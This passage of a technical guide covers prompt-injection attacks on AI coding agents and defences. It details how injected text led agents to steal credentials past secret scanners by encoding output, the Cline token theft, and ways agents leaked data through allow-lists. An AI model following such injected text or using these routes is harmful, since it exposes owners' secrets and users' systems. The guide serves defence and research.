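Copilot's agent had the most protection. GitHub removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned its commits for secrets and restricted its network access. But other programs on the same machine still held the credentials, and the agent's commands could inspect those programs. Encoding the output hid the credentials from the scanner. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent normally sends its work there, so the agent could publish the encoded file in a pull request.

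The Copilot attack did need a person to assign the issue to the agent, though that person would see only a harmless request. Guan gives no success rates for any of the three attacks, so the results show that they can work but not how often.

Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code GitHub Actions soon afterwards. The agent's shell commands could run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach them. In Microsoft's test, the injected text led Claude to read the API key and print an altered version, which got past both Claude's safeguards and GitHub's secret scanner. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128.

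### What the vendors told their users

Vendors usually warn customers about a serious flaw by publishing an advisory and obtaining a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Security tools use CVEs to alert anyone running an affected version. None of the three vendors published an advisory or obtained a CVE for Comment and Control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan said he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version.

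GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that posed no significant security risk. It reopened the report after he used the product's code to show that GitHub had designed the product to prevent this kind of theft, but it still described the problem as an "architectural limitation".

There is a reasonable case for treating a model's tendency to follow injected text this way, since every version is affected and no single update will remove it. That doesn't justify silence about a flaw in the harness, such as a filter that protects one program but not another, because a vendor can fix such a flaw in a particular release and owners need to know which one.

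Owners therefore can't take the absence of an alert as evidence that their version is safe. A workflow that always uses the latest version gets fixes quickly, but it would also have received any malicious change made through the flaw that RyotaK found. Pinning the version and assigning someone to check new releases is safer.

### The Novee Security findings

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the agents' default configurations. The problem is therefore hard to blame on careless customers.

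An account with no privileges in the repository could run code on the runners for Anthropic's and Google's agent repositories by opening an issue, according to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026). In Google's case, the attack reached credentials in the environment of the parent process that had started the agent's command. Copilot's filter had left a similar gap. A later flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code let an attacker send data out by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

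Unlike Comment and Control, the attack on OpenAI's repository uses one agent run to create instructions for the next. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex more than once to look for duplicate issues. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that an attacker could mislead one run into writing an AGENTS.md file, which the next run would read as instructions. Keeping the malicious issue away from the later run would not have prevented this.

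The vendors responded more openly than they had in April. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE, CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input.

Those fixes don't automatically correct workflows that customers have written or copied. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Attacks on these repositories might not succeed, because each repository may give its agent different tools and credentials.

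### Inspecting a hostile library

A coding agent on a developer's computer can be exposed in the same way, even when the developer asks it only to check for security problems. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. Its researchers added hostile files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, and asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both products were in modes that let them run commands without asking the user, provided an AI check judges the commands safe.

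The agents ran the attacker's program on the host machine when using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something wrong with the planted files but ran the program anyway. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate.

Friendly Fire fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting vulnerabilities, but the researchers contacted both companies and offered to help them verify the findings. Their account doesn't include a reply from either company.

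Mozilla's 0DIN team had shown a similar danger in June with the failing setup package described earlier. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, not just its text. Help Net Security reports no vendor response to the demonstration.

The AI Now researchers conclude that nobody should use an agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems to read untrusted data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI rejects their broader doubts about AI in cyber defence. He blames a common but flawed setup that combines untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems, with only an AI safety check between them.

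Both would reject the setup in the demonstration, but they differ on whether separating those powers is enough. The AI Now researchers point to past flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but their own attack did not try to escape a sandbox. Friendly Fire is therefore strong evidence against inspecting an unknown library on a machine that holds passwords, but much weaker evidence against inspecting it on an isolated machine that holds none.

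### The Cline release and other real attacks

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. The best-documented real incident involved Cline, a popular coding agent, in February 2026.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms this and describes the only change as a script that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Grith, a security vendor, puts the number of affected machines at 4,000 in its headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*.

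How the attacker got the token is less certain. Security researcher Adnan Khan had already found a way to steal it, described in *Clinejection*. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, Cline used Claude Code to sort every new issue. The agent could run commands, and its prompt included the issue's title, so a malicious title could lead it to install a package that an attacker controlled.

The sorting job did not hold the publishing token, but it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache to run code in the publishing job and steal its tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases. Someone who checked only the sorting job's credentials would have missed this route.

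Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the AI workflows within 30 minutes, according to Grith. When Cline began replacing its credentials the next day, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It found the mistake on 11 February, but the attacker still had a working token on 17 February.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Another investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published it and then attacked the issue-sorting workflow. Khan says he ran that test on a copy of Cline's repository. The release was unauthorised and most likely began with an injected issue title, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly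 confirmed how the token was stolen.

Other real attempts have no known victims. Microsoft describes an issue, written as a feature request, that led an AI bot to open a PR adding hidden code to a documentation site. If someone had merged it, the code would have stolen the tokens that keep visitors logged in. The repository was a fork of a large project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test what worked. Nakibly and Babo found 19 attempts by real attackers to steal agents' secrets, but that doesn't show that any secrets were stolen.

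Some attacks on users of coding agents may not involve prompt injection. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware there. The malware would steal credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Some coding tools can run commands from a project's settings files, so such malware may not need to mislead a model.

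### Signs to look for in the logs

These cases suggest several signs that an agent may have followed an attacker's text. Some appear in the runner's log, but others appear only in the records of GitHub, the model provider or the package registry.

| Sign | What it may mean | Related case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads environment variables, inspects other programs or opens system files | It is collecting credentials | Comment and Control |
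| A comment or commit contains a key or a long encoded block | A secret has left the runner | Comment and Control |
| An unfamiliar app starts a run, or an issue changes just after a run starts | Someone is bypassing the check on who may give instructions | RyotaK's tests |
| The agent installs a package that its task doesn't need | It is running an attacker's code | Cline |
| A sorting or review job changes a shared cache or an instruction file | The attack may spread to a later job | Cline, Novee |
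| A key is active at a new network address, or calls a service that the workflow never uses | Someone has stolen the key | Microsoft's advice |
| A package version appears without a matching release job | Someone has stolen a publishing token | Cline |

Some of these actions have innocent explanations. A test may need to read an environment variable, and a build may update the cache. The same actions are more suspicious in a job that only sorts issues or comments on code.

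The owner should keep the agent's full log private, because a detailed public log can reveal secrets. The log should include the exact text the model received, since an attacker can edit or delete an issue afterwards.

If any of these signs suggests a theft, the owner should replace every credential the job could reach, including those of other jobs that share its cache or files. Someone should then try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. This check could have exposed Cline's mistake before the unauthorised release.

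## Marking, filtering and training against injected text

Most of the attacks described so far worked because a model acted on an outsider's text. Several defences are meant to make that less likely by marking the text, filtering it or training the model to treat it differently. Each relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
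| Warning in the system prompt | Tells the model not to follow instructions in outside text | The model keeps to the warning, whatever the outside text contains |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | The harness knows which text came from outside, and the marks affect the model's behaviour |
| Classifier | Flags or removes text that looks like an injection | Injections look different from ordinary text |
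| Instruction hierarchy | Trains the model to rank instructions by source | The harness labels each source correctly |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Train the model on examples of injections | The training carries over to new attacks |

### Warnings and spotlighting

A warning is the easiest defence to add, because it takes only a few sentences in the system prompt. It can work well in simple cases, and together with labels on the data it greatly improved GPT-4's score in the separation test by Zverev and colleagues. But the warning is just more text in the same context, and an attacker can write text to counter it.

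Spotlighting marks outside text and warns the model about it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Keegan Hines and colleagues, describes several versions. In the simplest, called delimiting, the harness puts one symbol before the outside text and another after it, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the closing symbol can include it in the text to end the marked section early, so the harness should choose new symbols for each request or remove any copies from the text.

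Datamarking repeats a mark throughout the text, for example in place of every space, to show where each fragment came from. Another version encodes the whole text, for example in Base64. The model has to decode the text before using it, so this version suits only models that decode reliably.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of spotlighting that inserted a mark every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of emails. The marks made the model less likely to follow injected instructions and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. However, the researchers found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text. This made the instructions harder to read but did not teach the model whose instructions to follow. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

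Garbling the source is a bigger problem for code review than for summarization, because a reviewer may need to notice one wrong character. It is probably better to use datamarking for PR descriptions, issues and help-desk tickets, and only delimiters for code. The harness also has to mark outside text from every route, since one unmarked route was enough for the Azure DevOps attack.

### Classifiers and their false alarms

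An injection classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's input or output and labels it safe or unsafe. Owners like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined four classifiers. Three are versions of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model. Their developers trained them on both harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

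Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 texts reaching the web shop's coding agent is hostile, and that the shop's classifier catches 99% of hostile texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million texts, it would catch 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

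| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Texts received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Texts flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098$$

Only about 1 flag in 100 marks a real injection. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Whether the shop can tolerate the false alarms depends on how many texts its agent reads. At 200 texts a day, the classifier raises about two false alarms a day, and a hostile text arrives every 50 days on average. A person could check two flags a day, but would dismiss about a hundred before seeing a real attack and might have stopped reading them carefully by then. The ratio is much worse on a large platform. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million GitHub items, and at that rate the same classifier would raise 33,000 false alarms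 for each attack.

Running flagged texts through a second classifier would help a lot if the two made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, the second would keep 98 of the 99 real flags and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half the remaining flags would be real. But two classifiers trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes.

False alarms are also likely to cluster in repository text such as contribution guides, which are full of commands, and the test files of security projects, which may contain sample attacks. A repository owner should therefore measure the false alarm rate on the project's own text before relying on a vendor's figure.

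When the classifier flags a file, the harness should send it to a person, or at least record the review as incomplete. If the harness drops the file from the review instead, an attacker can hide a flaw by adding a sentence that sets off the classifier.

### Training models to rank sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems normally give programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes ranking instructions in a similar way. The system prompt outranks user messages, which outrank tool results. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

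The researchers taught GPT-3.5 this ranking using made-up examples of conflicts, training it first on good answers and then by rewarding preferred ones, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). That later paper extends the idea to five levels and penalises some violations more than others. For example, letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules carries a larger training penalty than mishandling a conflict between two low levels.

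Unlike an operating system, which enforces its access levels, a model only learns a tendency to respect the ranking. This tendency also works against the owner when the harness mislabels text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers train models to give more weight to text with a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. Anthropic's security reviewer broke this requirement in the Comment and Control attack when it inserted a stranger's PR title directly into its prompt.

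### Training on separated inputs and pairs of answers

*StruQ* (2024), short for "structured queries", changes both the software and the model. The software puts the owner's instruction and the outside data in separate sections with special tokens between them, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so an attacker can't forge a boundary. The developers train the model on examples in which the data section contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

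Take the code comment that asks AI reviewers to write their findings in rhyme. The correct answer is an ordinary review. During training, the developers adjust the model to make each token of the ordinary review more likely. The measure they minimise is

$$\text{loss}=-\log p(\text{good answer})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. The rhyming review doesn't appear in the formula, so the training discourages it only indirectly.

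*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate sections but trains the model on pairs of answers. In each pair, the good answer carries out the owner's instruction and the bad answer follows the injected one. *May I have your Attention* (2025) explains that the developers build these pairs from existing training sets and apply a method called direct preference optimisation. Its loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\text{good})}{p_0(\text{good})}-\log\frac{p(\text{bad})}{p_0(\text{bad})}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

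Here *p*₀ is the probability before training, and β controls how strongly the training responds to changes. At the start nothing has changed, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the ordinary review and halves that of the rhyming one. The expression inside σ becomes log 4, σ becomes 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22. Widening the gap between the two answers lowers the loss, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to write.

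Both methods did well in their developers' tests. StruQ stopped a wide range of attacks written by people but was weaker against attacks optimised by a program. The optimised attacks succeeded in 89% and 97% of cases against two undefended models. They succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the published rates for both methods came mainly from tests with one injected request, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. With other injected tasks, the results for optimised attacks differed significantly from the published ones. A model can learn to ignore one kind of request without learning to ignore requests from untrusted sources in general.

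### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew about the defences and kept trying. The reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. The researchers used automated attacks that adapted to each response and ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

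Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model, and the automated attacks beat them in 98% and 100% of cases respectively. The attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's designers, was among the paper's main contributors. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign, rose from the 2% originally reported to 96% in the paper's tests.

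Two defences rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user.

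The table gives results for MELON and six other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. "Repeated request" means the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text. The attack columns show the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. The adaptive attack had up to 800 tries at each case.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
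|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. It was even less informative for GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the same model without a defence.

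PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI caused the same drop and gave less protection. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion but did little to stop the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that marking text and repeating the request protect a model no better than having no defense. That is nearly true for Gemini, but spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to dismiss. However, the attack search varied a good deal between runs, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate. Their account of spotlighting mentions only delimiters, so the results may not apply to datamarking or encoding.

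People did better than the automated search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The paper mainly argues that a test can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is sound, so developers should try as hard as possible to break a new defence and publish the attempt. The researchers still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defence. They left out defences that settle the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because that design would have blocked the attacks in most of their scenarios.

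These results describe a worst case. The researchers deliberately set no realistic limit on the attacker's effort, and for some classifiers the attacker could see the confidence score after each try. A stranger who files one issue has neither advantage. But an attacker can rehearse on a copy of a public project's reviewer, as Alexopoulos and colleagues showed, and the search didn't need many tries. Against an undefended Llama 3.3, half of its successes came within 14 tries. Against Meta SecAlign, the same model with extra training, that figure rose to 37, but the training didn't change the outcome much.

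### What developers have changed since

Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier research on image recognition that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection, while training against attacks that improve along with the model has given some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a method like the second, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes new injections during training and the model learns to resist them while still completing its legitimate tasks.

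In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injection attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The model scored 99.99% on conflicts between a user and higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and testing, so Astra may do better against that attacker than against others.

Outside testing is a useful check. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied 1,810 attacks from rounds it held in early 2026. The tests cover coding, other tool use and computer use, in which an agent operates a screen. OpenAI reports one combined result for all three. Anthropic has also published results on a Gray Swan benchmark, in the system card for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the given number of attempts.

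| Model | Published by | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because the companies did not run identical tests, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's rate in the same document, and Astra's was a little under a third. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra.

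The number of attempts matters because small risks add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At OpenAI's own failure rate of 0.21%, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts would be about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%, so they were probably harder to resist than OpenAI's. They were also a fixed set, collected before Astra's release, and nobody had revised them against it. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, the result is weak evidence of how Astra would withstand a determined attacker who studies it.

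Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on all of its injection tests. If the Gray Swan test stayed the same, the attack success rate within 15 attempts should be around 2% or lower. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested in Claude Code and computer use. Refusing a user who asks for malware and resisting an instruction that a stranger hid in a file are different problems, and a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other.

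Separate figures for coding are harder to find, and those for older Claude models don't show a clear trend. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. For the later Opus 4.8, it reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. The attacks on Opus 4.8 came from an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan. The newer model probably faced a stronger attack rather than becoming worse at resisting injections, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

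Coding agents seem easier to protect than agents that operate a screen. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but those scenarios don't include code review or command-line work.

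Smaller models are catching up with larger ones at resisting injected text. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of weaker results in computer use. These findings matter to repository owners who run a cheap model on every new issue. Most of the tests measured the model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

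An owner should look up the results for the exact model in use and check which tasks they cover, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the safeguards were on. A harness that calls the model directly may not have the same safeguards as the vendor's own product.

### Why false assurances get through

All these defences do more against injected instructions than against false assurances. The false comment that another service has already checked the shopper's text contains no instruction, so a classifier trained to find instructions has nothing to flag. A classifier trained to flag claims like this one would also flag much honest documentation. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, classifiers had the same problem with some injected instructions. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary notes, and the researchers doubt that a classifier could catch them without many more false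 alarms.

An instruction hierarchy doesn't help either, because it only settles conflicts between instructions, and the comment doesn't conflict with the owner's instruction to look for flaws. A model can follow that instruction completely and still reach the wrong verdict because it takes the comment as evidence.

SecAlign's training has the same gap. In its training pairs, the bad answer follows the attacker's instruction instead of the owner's request. A review that wrongly passes the search function still answers the owner's request, so the training doesn't mark it as bad. Developers could build different pairs, in which the code is vulnerable, the comment calls it safe and the good answer reports the flaw. They would also need pairs with true comments, or the model might learn to distrust all documentation. Even with both kinds of pairs, the model would still have to be able to find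 the flaw.

Marks and warnings can help a little more, because they can show the model that a claim came from the contributor. In a test by Shahriar and colleagues, such a warning helped some models but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse, so an owner should test one before relying on it. A second review without comments or PR metadata is more dependable.

Gray Swan's attacks try to make an agent do something harmful, such as stealing data, destroying it or spending money without permission, so the developers' injection scores don't measure how often a false explanation gets a vulnerable change approved. In SEVRA-BENCH, the attacker only had to describe a vulnerable change persuasively, and even the most resistant reviewers let through up to about 30% of the changes under some descriptions. The models and tests differ, so the rates can't be compared precisely, but a 2% injection rate doesn't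 mean that a reviewer misses only 2% of the flaws that come with a false explanation.

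## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow hostile text, so an agent's owner has to decide in advance what a misled model will be able to do. Limits on access, such as withholding passwords from an AI reviewer so that it can't reveal them, work however the attacker words the text.

### Two tests for a configuration

One test for the risk of data theft is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes this combination and points out that almost anything can be a way out, because an agent can put stolen text in the address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe. Vendors advertise that theirs catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

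Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should validate its actions. Deleting a file counts as a change under this rule, although it sends no data out.

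The web shop's reviewer fails both tests, even though the repository is public and its code is no secret.

| Property | The shop's reviewer now | The model after the redesign below |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Reads strangers' PRs, issues and help-desk tickets | Reads strangers' PRs |
| Private data or sensitive systems | Reads tickets and can reach the model key and GitHub token | None |
| Changes or outside communication | Posts public comments, approves PRs, uses the internet | Fills in a form that a program checks |

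Willison usually finds it easiest to remove an agent's means of sending data out. But a public code reviewer has to read strangers' code and publish its findings, so it is best to remove its access to private data instead.

A reviewer can pass these tests and still be unsafe. One that can approve PRs but has no access to private data arguably has only two of Meta's three properties, but those two are enough for an attacker to get a flawed change merged.

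### Splitting the review into jobs

The shop can keep private data away from the model by dividing the review between separate machines.

1. A fetching program downloads the PR's code and description with a read-only token. It contains no language model and passes on only the files.
2. The reviewer reads those files on a fresh machine that has no secrets and no internet access. It can open files and run tests there.
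3. The reviewer fills in a form, and the harness deletes the machine.
4. A publishing program, also without a language model, checks the form and posts the findings. Only this program has a token that can write to GitHub.

The form might look like this:

```json
{
  "commit": "4f1c9e2",
  "findings": [
    {
      "file": "search.py",
      "line": 42,
      "type": "sql-injection",
      "note": "The query includes the shopper's text without a placeholder."
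    }
  ]
}
```

The publishing program checks that the commit is the PR's latest, that the diff contains each file and line, and that each type is on a fixed list. If any check fails, it records a failed review. The program posts the note as plain text and never inserts it into a command. OWASP recommends removing images and hidden links from an agent's output, because an image's address can carry data out when a reader's browser loads the image.

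The vendor usually runs the model on its own servers, so the reading machine needs one connection to reach it. A relay outside the machine can hold the model's API key and forward only requests to generate text.

With this design, the reviewer can no longer search the help desk or look up documentation online, so the owner has to supply approved documents and install the project's libraries beforehand. The note is free text, so an attacker may still use it to mislead the next reader. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to another, so a coding agent that fixes the findings should receive the note under the same restrictions as an issue filed by a stranger.

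The publishing program must not be a second language model, because that model could follow an injected instruction in the note and misuse the token that can write to GitHub.

### Tokens and triggers

On GitHub, the workflow can give each job different permissions. The fetching job needs `contents: read`, and the publishing job needs `pull-requests: write`. The write permission also allows changes such as editing a PR's title, so the publishing program has to be written to post only comments. OWASP also recommends credentials that last only for the current task.

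Narrow tokens take work to maintain, and a job can fail when its task changes, so owners are tempted to grant more access than necessary. If an agent has to hold a cloud key, Willison suggests using one from a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

The owner can let any PR start the reading job, because that job holds no secrets. The main remaining risk is the bill, which a limit on runs per contributor can control. The shop's coding agent needs a stricter rule because it can open PRs. It should start only when someone with write access asks, and the harness should check that account's actual permission and save the issue's text at that moment. RyotaK's attacks on Claude Code GitHub Actions exploited gaps in both safeguards. Under this rule, strangers' issues wait for a maintainer, who may still approve one without seeing its hidden text.

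### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

A sandbox protects secrets only if every tool runs inside it. In a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the file-reading tools would not open a file of keys, so the model read it with a shell command, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

Sandboxes take time to set up, and tests that need a database will need a copy with invented data. An agent may also escape through a flaw in the sandbox, so the machine running the sandbox should hold nothing valuable. Nor can a sandbox stop an agent from misusing access that the owner has allowed. For example, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message.

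Many products restrict outbound traffic with an allow-list, a list of permitted sites. Willison describes several ways in which researchers got around such rules.

| Product | What the rules allowed | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A site that records the requests it receives | The agent put the data in a web address there |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded files with the attacker's API key |
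| Claude's web tool | Links on pages it had already fetched | The agent spelled out the data by following a link for each letter |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images from a domain that had expired | The researchers registered the domain and read its logs |

The Cowork case shows why the relay in the split design should add the shop's own key to each request, discard any other key and reject file uploads. Otherwise, an attacker could use the one permitted connection to collect whatever is on the machine.

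OpenAI uses fixed limits on outbound requests in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out in June 2026. Willison likes this approach because no AI system decides which requests to allow. OpenAI warns that a hidden instruction can still affect the accuracy of an answer. It can also affect the accuracy of a code review.

### Human approval and its limits

Asking a person to approve every risky action becomes a weaker safeguard when nearly all the requests are harmless, because people stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid developers who used a coding agent without knowing what the study was testing. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to Willison's account.

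Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI check decides whether a command may run, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic made this mode the default on most plans in August 2026. The comparison supports automated checks over constantly asking users for approval, but it comes from the vendor, and 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injected text. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But those attempts used only 72 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be up to about 4%. The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire demonstration in July had got a malicious program past a check of this kind. Willison doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious package in a project's ordinary-looking test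 instructions.

Human approval is most useful when requests for it are rare and show what will happen. OWASP recommends requiring approval before an agent in a CI pipeline pushes commits, changes workflows or reaches sensitive resources. The agent can run other commands in the sandbox without approval, since a bad command there can damage only a temporary machine.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

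The split design suits a reviewer because its task is always the same. A coding agent gets a different task each time, so its owner can't write a form for every one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which makes a similar separation for each request. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. A privileged model plans the work without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

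Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to find the customer who reported a problem with apostrophes and tell them that the search box works again. The privileged model might write this plan, adapted from an example in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues' *CaMeLoT* (2026):

```python
tickets = search_tickets("apostrophe")
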